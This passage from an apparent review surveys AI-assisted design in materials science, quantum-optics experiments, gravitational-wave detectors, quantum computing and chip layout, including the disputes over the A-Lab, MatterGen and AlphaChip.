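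On the same day, a group led by Gerbrand Ceder at Berkeley described the A-Lab, in which robots mixed powders, heated them and examined the products with X-rays. Software planned the recipes and interpreted the X-ray patterns. The group reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days, and described the compounds as new.

Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues went through the A-Lab's data and argued in 2024 that it hadn't made any new materials. Much of the disagreement was about disorder. The computer may predict a crystal in which two metals occupy separate sites in a regular pattern, when in the real material they are scattered at random over the same sites. The two versions can have similar X-ray patterns, and the disordered one may have been in the literature for decades. Palgrave and Schoop's group thought that about two-thirds of the compounds the A-Lab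 claimed to have made were known, disordered versions of the predicted ones.

Ceder replied that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than the A-Lab's software, but that the purpose was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a fair defence of the robots' work, but not of the count of new materials, which depended on the software's analysis.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list of predicted crystals in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at once. Many were small variations on known compounds, and others contained scarce radioactive elements. Google DeepMind stood by its claims and pointed to the hundreds of predicted structures that other scientists had synthesized. Both sides can be right, because a crystal can be stable and possible to make without being very useful.

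Microsoft's MatterGen, published in *Nature* in January 2025, tries to produce useful materials by generating crystals with requested properties. Like RFdiffusion, it starts from random positions and removes noise. The team requested a bulk modulus (resistance to being squeezed) of 200 gigapascals and made one of the suggested materials, a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Its measured bulk modulus was 169 gigapascals, which is reasonably close for a first attempt.

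However, the two metals in the sample were disordered. In a 2025 preprint, the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the sample was a compound first reported in 1972 and already in MatterGen's training data. This was the second time the same problem had come up, and the way the computer represents crystals is a likely cause. If it puts one kind of atom at each site, it can't represent a crystal with randomly mixed sites, so it can easily present a known disordered material as a new ordered one.

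Robots have had clearer success where the result is easier to measure. Duettmann and Lewis record that Ben Goertzel, at the Foresight workshops, dismissed connecting AI directly to laboratory equipment as cumbersome and expensive. A US bioenergy centre has since done it. AZoM's *Automated Biofoundry Robotics Overcome Low Efficiency Bottlenecks in Protein Design* (2026) describes how one model suggests changes to a known enzyme, robots make and test the variants, and another model uses the results to plan the next round. The system increased the activity of two industrial enzymes by 16 and 26 times. Because the robots physically test the property the researchers want to improve, there is no simulation gap and little room to dispute the results. But the system starts from enzymes that already work, which is easier than inventing one.

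### What this means for Drexler's proposal

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described machines that would manufacture things atom by atom. Working in a vacuum, they would hold a reactive molecule on a tip and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond formed only there. He based his case on the facts that no known law of physics forbids this and that every living cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that follow genetic instructions to build proteins one amino acid at a time.

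Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a football-shaped carbon molecule, thought it was impossible for a machine to build molecules atom by atom. In a 2001 article for *Scientific American*, he argued that a chemical reaction involves five to fifteen atoms in a tiny space. A machine would need a finger to control each atom, and there isn't room for that many. The atoms would also stick to the fingers and not come off. He called these the fat fingers and sticky fingers problems.

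Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes don't have them either, and they guide reactions by holding whole molecules in position. In an exchange that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley shifted to a better argument. If the machine works like an enzyme, he wrote, it presumably needs water, and living things have never made a crystal of silicon or a piece of steel. If it works without water, someone has to explain what chemistry it would use, because pushing two molecules together doesn't make them react as intended. Drexler answered that much ordinary chemistry happens without water, and that a machine that controls where molecules meet could prevent unwanted reactions.

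The objection about fingers fails because Drexler hadn't suggested the method it criticized. In 2003 a Japanese group even used the tip of a microscope to pull a single silicon atom out of a surface and put one back, by mechanical contact alone. The objection about chemistry is much harder to dismiss. A panel of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates or speeds such machines might achieve, and it recommended experiments.

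The results with proteins support the first part of Drexler's plan, in which protein design would provide the early molecular machines. Researchers can now design proteins that fold as intended and bind or cut a chosen target. They needed models trained on many natural proteins to do this reliably, so his hope that automated engineering would help also looks right.

The same results offer little support for the later part, the dry factory. The designed proteases work in water, and the zinc enzymes became reliable only after the chemists specified the position of a water molecule, much as Smalley would have expected. Tumbleweed can be controlled from outside, but it doesn't carry or build anything. Self-assembled DNA crystals position pieces many nanometres across, not single atoms. GNoME and MatterGen suggest which crystals might exist, but people still make those crystals by heating powders.

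No one has yet demonstrated a machine that carries out a long series of programmed bond-forming steps with very few mistakes. If each step works 99.9% of the time, a product that takes 1,000 steps is perfect 37% of the time. A cube of diamond 20 nanometres on a side contains about 1.4 million atoms. To build it one atom at a time with the same chance of a perfect result, a machine would have to make fewer than one error per million steps, unless it could find and repair its mistakes. Better design software might suggest tips and reactions to try, but only experiments can establish the error rate.

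## What have machines designed for quantum experiments and quantum computers?

Physicists can calculate the behaviour of a few photons, the particles of light, almost exactly. A program that designs a small optical experiment therefore avoids the rough approximations that hamper molecular design, so its predictions are easier to trust. Quantum computers are harder to design this way because ordinary computers can't simulate the larger ones exactly.

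### Entanglement and its dimension

Two photons are entangled when only the pair has a complete description and neither photon has one of its own. A photon's wave can twist like a corkscrew, and physicists number the amount of twist. In the state

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\big(|0,0\rangle + |1,1\rangle + |2,2\rangle\big)$$

each photon is equally likely to show a twist of 0, 1 or 2, but both always show the same one. A pair of matching socks behaves like that too. Entangled photons, however, also give related results in other kinds of measurement, to a degree that no properties fixed in advance could explain. The dimension of the entanglement is the smallest number of terms that can describe the state, which here is three. With three photons, each can have a different dimension. For example, suppose the second and third photons can each have a twist of 0 or 1, and the first has a different twist,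 from 0 to 3, for each of their four combinations. If the state combines all four cases, the first photon has four-dimensional entanglement with the other two, while each of the others has only two-dimensional entanglement with the rest. Physicists write this as (4,2,2).

### How MELVIN searched

It is hard to guess which arrangement of parts will produce a given quantum state. Krenn, Malik and colleagues in Vienna wrote a program called MELVIN to find such arrangements (*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, 2015).

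Each of MELVIN's virtual experiments started with two crystals lit by a laser. Now and then a crystal would turn one laser photon into a pair of less energetic photons with three-dimensional entanglement. MELVIN's toolbox contained beam splitters, mirrors, prisms, holograms that change a photon's twist, and a sorter that separates odd twists from even ones. The program placed these parts at random in six paths, two of which were empty at the start, so there were about 10^15 possible arrangements. One of the four photons served as a trigger, so experimenters would count the other three only when it reached its detector in the right state. MELVIN then used algebra to work out the state of the remaining three. If that state met the criteria, the program simplified the design and reported it. Otherwise it started again.

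Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020) explain in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* that random search worked in such a large space partly because they defined success broadly. One of their targets was a three-dimensional GHZ state (named after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger) in which three photons always match. Many other states are just as good, because simple parts can turn one twist into another, and accepting them gave the program more than 2 million times as many targets. MELVIN also did the quick checks first. For example, if any photon had fewer than three different twists, the state couldn't be the right one, so the program skipped the slow calculation of its entanglement.

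MELVIN could also store a successful set-up and reuse it as a single part. The team tested this on cyclic operations. A three-step cycle, for example, might change a twist of 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. Without reuse, 250 hours of searching found only a few four-step and six-step cycles, and no three-step or eight-step ones. With reuse, each of ten runs found the three-step and six-step cycles within 3 hours and the four-step and eight-step cycles within 8.

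In about 150 hours on a laptop, MELVIN found 51 experiments that produce different kinds of entanglement. One was the first practical design for a three-dimensional GHZ state, which a laboratory created more than three years later. Some designs contained odd but sensible tricks. The toolbox had no filter for dimming a beam, so MELVIN used a beam splitter to discard half the light. In 50 of the 51 designs, it left one of the four photon paths unmixed with the others. The physicists worked out that this eliminates cases in which both photon pairs come from the same crystal.

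### The ten-dimensional state

Those double emissions were useful in another search, which accepted many kinds of three-photon entanglement. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger report that MELVIN had produced 21 kinds after about 50,000 processor-hours. Each crystal's pair had three-dimensional entanglement, so the physicists expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. Twenty stayed within that limit, but one reached ten. It is the seemingly impossible state in the collection by Dharna and colleagues.

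The limit of nine assumes that each crystal emits one pair of photons, but four photons can also appear when one crystal emits two pairs and the other emits none. In MELVIN's design, all these possibilities could set off the same detectors, and nothing in the experiment recorded which had happened. The possibilities therefore combined in a single quantum state, and the extra terms took the entanglement beyond nine dimensions.

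Nobody had put this technique in the toolbox. The physicists later found it was related to a 1991 experiment by Zou, Wang and Mandel, which they hadn't known about. In that experiment, each of two crystals could produce a pair of photons, and one output path from the first crystal exactly overlapped one from the second. When a photon arrived along the shared path, nobody could tell which crystal had produced it. Its partner was therefore in a superposition of the two remaining paths, although the beams in those paths had never met.

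Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) describe in *Entanglement by Path Identity* how they isolated the idea. They let MELVIN overlap the paths of several crystals and took away its beam splitters, and it still found entangled states. They then restricted it to two polarisations, and the simple solution it found finally let them understand the principle and apply it to other cases.

One of their schemes uses four crystals and four paths, a, b, c and d. Two of the crystals make horizontally polarised pairs, one in a and c and the other in b and d. The other two make vertically polarised pairs, in a and b and in c and d. Suppose that two pairs appear and there is one photon in every path. Either both horizontal crystals fired or both vertical ones did, because any other combination would put two photons in one path and leave another empty. If nothing reveals which crystals fired, the four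 photons are in the state

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\big(|H,H,H,H\rangle + |V,V,V,V\rangle\big).$$

None of the crystals produces entangled photons by itself. The entanglement exists only because there is no record of where the photons came from.

The scheme should tolerate some misalignment. According to the formula in *Entanglement by Path Identity*, the probability of finding all four photons horizontal falls from 50% to about 30% if each overlapping path passes only 81% of the light from the earlier crystals. Reducing the laser power at the later crystals brings the probability back to 50% but produces fewer photons. A Vienna group reported a laboratory version of the technique in *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019).

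### Experiments as graphs

The four-crystal scheme is easier to follow as a graph. Each path is a dot, or vertex, and each crystal is a line, or edge, between the two paths it feeds. The edge's colour represents the photons' mode, such as polarisation or twist. If the two photons have different modes, the edge has a different colour at each end. Every detector registers exactly one photon when the edges for the crystals that fired touch each vertex once. Mathematicians call such a set of edges a perfect matching.

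Each edge $e$ also has a complex number $w_e$, its weight, which represents the strength and phase of the process. The amplitude for a particular combination of colours $c$ is

$$\omega_c = \sum_M \prod_{e \in M} w_e,$$

where the sum covers every perfect matching $M$ that produces those colours. Two matchings with amplitudes of 1 and −1 cancel out, just as two light waves can produce darkness.

A sequence of numbers was a clue to the connection with graphs. For two, four, six and eight photons, there are 1, 1, 6 and 6,240 ways to arrange crystals in layers so that each layer covers every path once and each pair of paths has exactly one crystal. Graph theorists already knew this sequence, which counts the ways to divide a complete graph (one with an edge between every pair of vertices) into perfect matchings.

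Graphs also make mistakes easy to spot. *Entanglement by Path Identity* proposed a GHZ state of six photons in five dimensions, using five layers of three crystals. The first layer has a crystal for paths a and b, the second has one for d and f, and the third has one for c and e. If these three crystals each emit a photon pair, every detector registers a photon, but the photons don't match, so the state contains an extra term and isn't the intended GHZ state. Bogdanov's lemma, a 2017 result, implies that if terms can't cancel one another, such experiments can produce GHZ states of six or more photons in at most two dimensions.

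It was harder to settle whether cancellation could make the larger states possible. A design for six photons in three dimensions must satisfy 729 equations with 135 adjustable weights. Numerical searches found no design, but that doesn't prove that none exists. *A Tensor-Algebraic No-Go Theorem for High-Dimensional Photonic Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger States* (Krenn, Firsching and colleagues, 2026) proves that no design exists for four or more photons when there are at least as many dimensions as photons. AlphaProof Nexus, a system that combines language models with a program for checking proofs, found the argument.

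The proof constructs a weighted sum of all the amplitudes. With N photons, a vertex has only N − 1 possible partners but at least N colours, so the coefficients for its colours can be chosen to make every perfect matching contribute zero. The sum isn't zero for a GHZ state, so no such graph can produce that state.

Krenn and colleagues also list a proof from September 2026, by Rishi Rajasekaran with the help of AI tools, that six or more photons never allow more than two dimensions. The proof has passed a machine check, but nobody has yet worked through and understood it, and their main text still treats the range between two dimensions and the number of photons as open. If the proof holds, it will give designers a reason to stop looking, much as a performance bound does in optics. It covers only experiments that these graphs can represent, so it doesn't exclude designs that use other resources.

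### PyTheus

Graphs also improved the search. MELVIN had to choose between separate parts, so it couldn't use gradients to decide what to change. A graph's weights vary smoothly, so a program can use gradients to adjust them. According to *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), MELVIN's successor, THESEUS, found the best weights this way instead of searching at random. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Quantum Technologies* (2022) describes the switch to graphs as replacing a search space that is in principle infinite with a finite one that has continuous parameters.

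Krenn's group then developed PyTheus, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* explains. PyTheus starts with a graph that represents all possible experiments of a certain size. It repeatedly adjusts the graph's weights to reduce the difference between the output and the desired state to zero. It then deletes edges that contribute little and optimises again to get a smaller design. Unlike grey pixels, intermediate weights can be built, because a laser can drive a crystal at intermediate strengths.

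*Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022) presents designs from this search. The group has since used language models to write general construction rules. One PyTheus design that a laboratory has built concerns entanglement swapping, which entangles two photons that have never been in the same place. The standard method, which Anton Zeilinger and colleagues proposed in 1993, starts with two entangled pairs, A with B and C with D. A joint measurement of B and C then leaves A and D entangled.

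When Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus to find the best way to do this, the result looked nothing like the standard method. Krenn told Quanta Magazine that he was convinced it must be wrong. The design used ideas from multiphoton interference, a different area of research, and was simpler than Zeilinger's. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed that it should work. In December 2024, a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that they had built the experiment and that it worked.

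Such a design can work with four crystals, each feeding two of the paths A, B, C and D. The first crystal feeds A and B, the second feeds C and D, and both give photons in A and D mode 0. The third feeds A and C, the fourth feeds B and D, and both give photons in A and D mode 1. Photons in B and C always get mode 0, and no crystal feeds both A and D. If each path contains one photon, either the first two crystals produced the photons or the last two did. The photons in A and D are therefore entangled, in a superposition of both having mode 0 and both having mode 1. The experiment needs no entangled pairs to start with and no joint measurement of B and C.

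This design is unusually clear evidence that a program can find an idea specialists have missed, because physicists had known about the task for almost thirty years, the new solution is simpler, and a separate laboratory confirmed it. The design wasn't necessary, though, since entanglement swapping already worked.

### Detectors for gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are ripples in space that come from events such as the collision of two black holes. The US observatory LIGO detects them by comparing laser light from two perpendicular arms, each 4 kilometres long. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

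Rana Adhikari of the California Institute of Technology, who had led the optimisation of LIGO's detectors, wanted to know whether an automated search could improve their design. He developed a search program called Urania with Krenn and Yehonathan Drori. Quanta Magazine reports that the physicists at first let the search use thousands of parts and distances of hundreds of kilometres. Adhikari called the results a mess that no person would have designed, and the team had to simplify them.

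The three describe the work in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023), which *Physical Review X* published in 2025. The search space is a large, adjustable network of lasers, mirrors, beam splitters and other parts. A mirror that reflects nothing has the same effect as no mirror, so Urania can change a detector's layout by adjusting continuous values. The objective is to reduce the noise that would hide a gravitational wave, either over a wide range of frequencies or in a band that suits a particular source, such as a supernova. The physicists compared the results with Voyager, a proposed LIGO upgrade designed by people.

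They published 50 of the best designs as a "Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo" and claimed that the designs could increase the observable volume of the universe by up to 50 times. Volume increases with the cube of distance, so a detector that covered 50 times the volume could detect sources about 3.7 times as far away. These gains are calculated, and nobody has built any of the detectors.

Adhikari gave a more modest estimate for LIGO itself, telling Quanta Magazine that its sensitivity would have been 10 or 15% better all along if the program's ideas had been available during construction. A 15% gain would let LIGO observe about 50% more space. One design adds a three-kilometre ring between the main instrument and the light detector. After months of analysis, Adhikari's team concluded that the design probably reduces quantum noise by a method that Russian physicists had identified decades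 earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally.

Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum-optics specialist at the University of Toronto, points out that thousands of people have thought hard about LIGO for 40 years, so anything new is something they all missed. That makes Urania better evidence for the performance claim than a comparison with a hurried design team would be. But the designers of a real detector must also consider cost, stray light and the systems that keep every mirror in position. Extra mirrors and rings make these problems harder, and a small prototype would be a good test of whether the design keeps its advantage. The Russian work also shows that people had already thought of the underlying physics, even if they hadn't used it in a detector.

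*Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* describes a case from fusion research that comes closer to supporting the necessity claim. A stellarator holds hot gas in a twisted magnetic field. Physicists had the idea in the 1950s, but they couldn't shape the field precisely enough, and interest faded after poor results. It revived in the late 1980s, when computers became powerful enough to calculate suitable fields and the coils to produce them. The German stellarator Wendelstein 7-X has 50 computer-designed superconducting coils, each about 3.5 metres across. The review dates its first stable hydrogen plasma to 2015, but the hydrogen campaign took place in early 2016.

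### Evolving a better sensor

Quantum states of light can also make measurements more precise. The error in measuring a wave's phase falls in proportion to 1/√N with N ordinary photons, but can fall in proportion to 1/N with suitable quantum states. For 100 photons, this could reduce the error from about 0.1 to 0.01 radians. Such states are hard to make, and losing even a few photons can cancel the advantage.

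Paul Knott used an evolutionary algorithm called Tachikoma to look for practical ways to make them. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger explain that it starts with random experiments made from parts that laboratories can already use, including adjustable beam splitters and photon detectors. The program mutates these experiments and selects those that would measure a phase most precisely with a given average number of photons. In simulation, some of the resulting designs were more than twice as precise as the best practical state then known.

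A later version, AdaQuantum, also looked for states that still work after some photons are lost. Its searches ran for 96 hours on 16 processor cores at the University of Nottingham. In related work, to guide the search before making slower calculations, the researchers used a neural network to sort candidate states into six categories. As of 2020, nobody had built the proposed experiments, so they are weaker evidence than the designs from MELVIN and PyTheus that laboratories have tested.

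### Parts, circuits and codes for quantum computers

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in superpositions of 0 and 1, and changes them with operations called gates. Designers have to lay out the hardware, choose a sequence of gates for each calculation and protect the qubits from errors.

Making four superconducting qubits interact at once is useful for simulating some physical systems, but most devices connect qubits only in pairs. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* describes a program that searched about 1,000 possible circuit layouts for a four-qubit coupler. It began with random component values and improved the promising ones using gradients and a method that uses the results from many candidates to guide each one's search. The program found the first efficient four-qubit coupler that resists noise, although the design had only been simulated at that stage.

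For larger chips, Hao Ai and Yu-xi Liu used neural networks to choose qubit settings that reduce crosstalk, the unwanted influence of one qubit on another. They trained one network to evaluate small circuits, then used its evaluations of medium-sized circuits to train a second network, which could design large ones. For simulated chips with about 870 qubits, they reported about half the error of the best earlier algorithm and a design time of 27 seconds instead of 90 minutes. They compared their method with another algorithm, not with engineers, so the result is stronger evidence that machines can save design effort than that they can exceed human ability.

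Simplifying circuits helps because some gates need far more resources than others. In many plans for error-corrected computers, the T gate is the most demanding of the common gates. AlphaTensor-Quantum, a program published in 2025 by Google DeepMind and collaborators, uses reinforcement learning to reduce the number of T gates. For a large class of circuits, a cube of zeros and ones can summarise everything the T gates do, apart from effects that less demanding gates can supply. The program tries to write the cube as a sum of simple pieces, with one T gate per piece. Any exact sum gives a correct circuit, so the program doesn't need to simulate it.

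AlphaTensor-Quantum found a way to multiply numbers in finite fields that resembles Karatsuba's method, discovered in 1960. Karatsuba's method multiplies two-digit numbers with three small multiplications instead of four. Applying it repeatedly reduces the multiplications needed for eight-digit numbers from 64 to 27. The program found the idea without being given it, but somebody who knew Karatsuba's method could have applied it to these circuits by hand.

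An error-correcting code spreads the information in one qubit over several, so that measurements can detect an error without revealing the information. In 2024 Jan Olle, Florian Marquardt and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program to design codes and the circuits that prepare them. The program added one gate at a time and received a higher score when the code could handle more errors. They reported codes with up to 25 physical qubits and a distance of up to 5. Distance is the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can damage the stored information undetected, so a code with distance 5 can correct any two errors.

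The program can check these codes because they have a compact mathematical description. To establish that a 25-qubit code has distance 5 by listing errors, it would have to check about 1.1 million, each affecting up to four qubits. For a 100-qubit code of distance 10, it would have to check nearly 4 × 10^16. People have done well in this area without automated discovery. In 2024 Google used 101 physical qubits to demonstrate a distance-7 version of the surface code, a family of codes that people developed from theory.

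### When the evaluator cannot simulate the device

A general description of n qubits contains 2^n complex numbers. If each number takes 16 bytes, describing 30 qubits takes about 17 gigabytes, which fits in a good desktop computer, and describing 50 takes about 18 million gigabytes. A description of 300 qubits contains more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Photons lead to the same problem. Armezzani, Jaouni and colleagues (2026), in *ESQUERANTO*, a simulator for designing optical experiments, give the number of ways to distribute N photons among M modes:

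$$\binom{M+N-1}{N}.$$

Ten identical photons can be distributed among 30 modes in about 640 million ways. Doubling both numbers raises the count to about 2.7 × 10^18. A faster computer helps only a little, because each extra photon or mode multiplies the work.

The exponential growth in computation applies to a full description of a device, and some devices have structure that avoids it. Simulators can also handle many more qubits when different parts of the device have little entanglement between them. But a program that uses such a simulator may never find the designs that most need a quantum computer, because those can have entanglement throughout. Ai and Liu's method has a similar weakness, because an evaluator trained on small circuits has no examples of any kind of interference that appears only in large devices.

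The simulator also limits which designs a search can find. Armezzani and colleagues point out that adding physics to a simulator makes its predictions more accurate and also lets a search find new designs. MELVIN could find its ten-dimensional state because its calculations allowed a crystal to emit two pairs, an event the physicists might have left out as a nuisance.

Engineers can evaluate designs on the quantum hardware itself instead of a simulator. *When AI meets quantum information* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a quantum device runs a circuit with adjustable gates, an ordinary computer uses the measurements to choose new settings, and the cycle repeats. But each run gives only a random sample of the possible results, so measuring an average to within about 0.01 can take 10,000 runs, and making it ten times as precise takes a hundred times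 as many.

Computing gradients also takes many runs. A common method tests two versions of the circuit for each setting, one with the setting moved up by a known amount (a quarter-turn for typical gates) and one with it moved down by the same amount. A circuit with 1,000 settings therefore needs 2,000 versions. With 10,000 runs of each, one gradient takes 20 million runs, or more than half an hour at 10,000 runs per second. An adjoint calculation would need only about two simulations, but it requires the complete state of the device, which measurements of real qubits don't provide.

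The gradients may also be too small to measure. In many deep circuits with random settings, their typical size shrinks exponentially as the number of qubits grows. The number of runs needed to distinguish a gradient from random variation can double with each added qubit, reaching about a trillion at 40 qubits. The gradients then give the search almost no guidance. Starting from a known good circuit or limiting the kinds of circuit can help, but both require some idea of which circuits are likely to work.

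Testing designs on hardware removes the gap between simulation and reality for that device, but the result may not transfer to another. Thompson's tone detector depended on the patch of silicon where it evolved, and a quantum circuit can similarly adapt to the faults of one processor. Testing candidates on several processors would reduce this risk, although quantum processors are much more expensive than the chips Thompson used.

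People who design quantum computers by hand can't simulate large ones either. They test gates in small groups, use theory to predict how the groups will work together, and add error correction for the faults that remain. This is Simon's modular approach, and it works only while crosstalk between the groups stays weak.

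## How far can AI design computer chips?

A processor is a good test of whether automated design scales from single components, such as antennas and light splitters, to whole systems, because it has billions of transistors grouped into units that all have to work together. Engineers manage this complexity by dividing the design into modules, as Simon's watchmaker Hora did. Software took over much of the design work decades before machine learning could help, so AI has to be compared with older software as well as with people.

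### The stages of chip design

A processor usually goes through the following stages, with some movement back and forth between them.

| Stage | What happens | Automation before machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Engineers choose the main units and how data moves between them | Little, apart from simulators that estimate performance |
| RTL (register-transfer level) code | Engineers describe what each unit does in every clock cycle, in a language such as Verilog | Little |
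| Functional verification | Engineers check that the code does what the specification requires | Partial: software runs the tests, but people write many of them |
| Logic synthesis | The code becomes a network of logic gates | Nearly complete |
| Floorplanning | The large blocks get their positions | Partial: engineers often move blocks by hand |
| Placement and routing | Millions of small cells and their wires get their positions | Nearly complete |
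| Sign-off | Final checks cover timing, power and manufacturing rules | Software does the checks, and engineers fix the failures |

After sign-off comes tape-out, when the designers send the finished layout to the factory.

Some of this automation is older than the microprocessor. In 1961 C. Y. Lee published a method for finding the shortest route for a wire around obstacles. In 1983 researchers at IBM used chip layout to demonstrate simulated annealing, a search method named after the slow cooling of metal. It makes random changes to a design and keeps every improvement. It also keeps a change that makes the score worse by Δ with probability

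$$e^{-\Delta/T},$$

where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. If a change makes the score worse by 1, the program keeps it 37% of the time when T is 1 but less than 1% of the time when T is 0.2. The search can therefore climb out of a poor local optimum early on and settle down later.

Nobody could place billions of transistors by hand, so searching for a good chip layout has been beyond human capacity for about forty years. Engineers still rely on the layouts that software produces because other software can check them.

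Machine learning entered the standard chip-design tools in the early 2020s. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* reports that Cadence and Synopsys, two of the largest makers of chip-design software, have each announced hundreds of designs completed with their AI-enhanced products. The early versions mostly tuned the later stages of the design process, while engineers still wrote the design and set its goals.

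### How AlphaChip places blocks

Google's AlphaChip, the best-known attempt to use AI in floorplanning, was described by Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021). It uses reinforcement learning to position macros, which are large blocks that mostly contain memory. Good positions matter because long wires slow a chip down and use more power, and too many wires in one area may be impossible to route.

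The program treats the circuit as a graph of parts and connections, and a neural network summarises it. A second network then places the macros one at a time on a grid by giving each free position a probability. Once all the macros are in place, an older method arranges the small cells around them in clusters, as if springs were pulling connected parts together. Only then does the program get a score:

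$$\text{reward} = -(\text{wire length} + \lambda \times \text{congestion} + \gamma \times \text{density}).$$

The constants λ and γ set how much congestion and density count. The program repeats this many times and adjusts the networks so that placements with good scores become more likely.

Routing the real wires would take too long, so the score is approximate. For each group of connected parts, the program draws the smallest box that contains them and adds its width to its height. Parts at (1,1), (4,2) and (3,5) fit in a box 3 units wide and 4 high, so their estimated wire length is 7.

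The team also trained AlphaChip on earlier chip blocks before giving it new ones, to let it learn from experience as engineers do. They reported that it took under six hours to produce floorplans that matched or beat those of human experts on all the main measures, while the experts took months.

### The dispute over AlphaChip

Other researchers doubted the comparison. Google had used blocks from its TPUs (AI chips), which outsiders couldn't examine, so Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, built a public test. They used the code that Google had released, filled in the missing parts, and compared the results with simulated annealing, a commercial tool and human designers. In their 2023 paper, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, the commercial tool generally did better than Google's method, and simulated annealing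 often did too.

They also found that the approximate score was a poor guide to the quality of the finished layout. Google's code used starting positions from a commercial tool when it grouped the small cells, so that tool might have contributed to Google's results. Kahng had written a favourable commentary for *Nature* when Google's paper came out, but he retracted it in 2023.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, argued in *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 that the *Nature* paper left out details others needed to reproduce it, and that its comparisons with older methods were too weak to support its claims.

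Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, answered in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). They said that Cheng and Kahng's group had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used far less computing power, stopped training too soon, and tested on older manufacturing processes. They also pointed out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. *Nature* had investigated the original paper, let it stand, and published an addendum in September 2024. Google released a trained version of the model at the same time.

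Skipping the earlier training is a serious flaw in a test of a method that is supposed to learn from experience. But Google had written in the notes with its code that training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than those in the paper, at least on one open-source processor, and the critics could reasonably have relied on that. Markov's employer and Google's interest in AlphaChip are reasons to check the arguments on both sides.

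Google's strongest evidence for AlphaChip is that the company kept using it. Google said in 2024 that AlphaChip had placed 10 blocks in one TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, with wires an average of 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in layouts by its engineers. These are company figures, and wire length is only part of what makes a layout good. According to Tom's Hardware, Google has not given a detailed update since.

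The dispute was still unresolved in 2026, partly because the two sides were answering different questions. Google's figures suggest that AlphaChip helps Google's engineers. The critics asked whether reinforcement learning works better than older software given the same time and computers. To find out, an independent group would need to run all the methods on the same modern blocks and compare the finished layouts after routing. Even a clear win for AlphaChip would only show that it can place blocks in a chip that people have already designed.

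### Evolution with a language model

Architecture and RTL code come earlier in the design process, when the hard part is deciding what the circuit should be. Engineers write the RTL code and the simulators for new architectures as programs, so a method that improves programs can also improve hardware.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, was an early method of this kind. It is an evolutionary algorithm in which a language model does the mutation. A person writes a program that can score answers to a problem and leaves one function in it to be improved. The system then repeats four steps:

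1. It picks two earlier versions of the function from an archive, favouring high scores and short programs, and puts them in a prompt with the worse one first.
2. A language model reads the prompt and writes what should be the next, better version.
3. The system runs the new version and scores the result automatically. It discards versions that crash, take too long or break the rules.
4. The rest go into the archive with their scores and can appear in later prompts.

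The system divides its archive into separate "islands" so that one early success doesn't take over the whole population. It periodically empties the weaker half of the islands and restarts them with good programs from the others.

In the card game Set, each card has four features with three options each, and players look for certain groups of three cards. The largest collection without such a group has 20 cards. Mathematicians study the same puzzle with more features. For eight features, the largest known collection had 496 cards until FunSearch wrote a program that builds one with 512. Such searches typically needed around a million attempts by the language model, nearly all of them useless. This didn't matter much because the scorer could check each attempt quickly and exactly. However, a search like this will also exploit any mistake in its scorer.

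AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025. FunSearch improved one short Python function, but AlphaEvolve can edit hundreds of lines across a whole program in almost any programming language. Its prompts can include background material, instructions and the results of earlier tests. It runs quick tests first and longer ones only on candidates that pass, and its archive combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites to keep a variety of programs. Stronger language models also produce better candidates, so thousands of attempts can be enough. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the 49 needed by the best general method known since 1969.

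Google also applied AlphaEvolve to the Verilog code for an arithmetic circuit in a TPU. The system removed some unnecessary bits, and engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked. Google planned to use the change in a future chip. However, the AlphaEvolve paper acknowledges that the ordinary synthesis software had independently found the same saving. This example shows why AI needs to be compared with older tools.

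### A better way to manage a cache

In *ArchAgent* (2026), a team that included Google researchers applied AlphaEvolve to a more demanding problem, cache replacement. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When the cache is full, the replacement policy determines which data to remove.

A common policy removes the item that has gone unused for longest. Suppose a cache has room for two items and a program uses A, B and C in a repeating cycle. When C arrives, the policy removes A, which the program needs next. It then removes B to make room for A, just before B is needed, and so on, so the cache never helps. If all the requests were known in advance, the cache could serve half of them. Real policies don't have that information, so architects have spent decades devising ways to predict what a program will need next.

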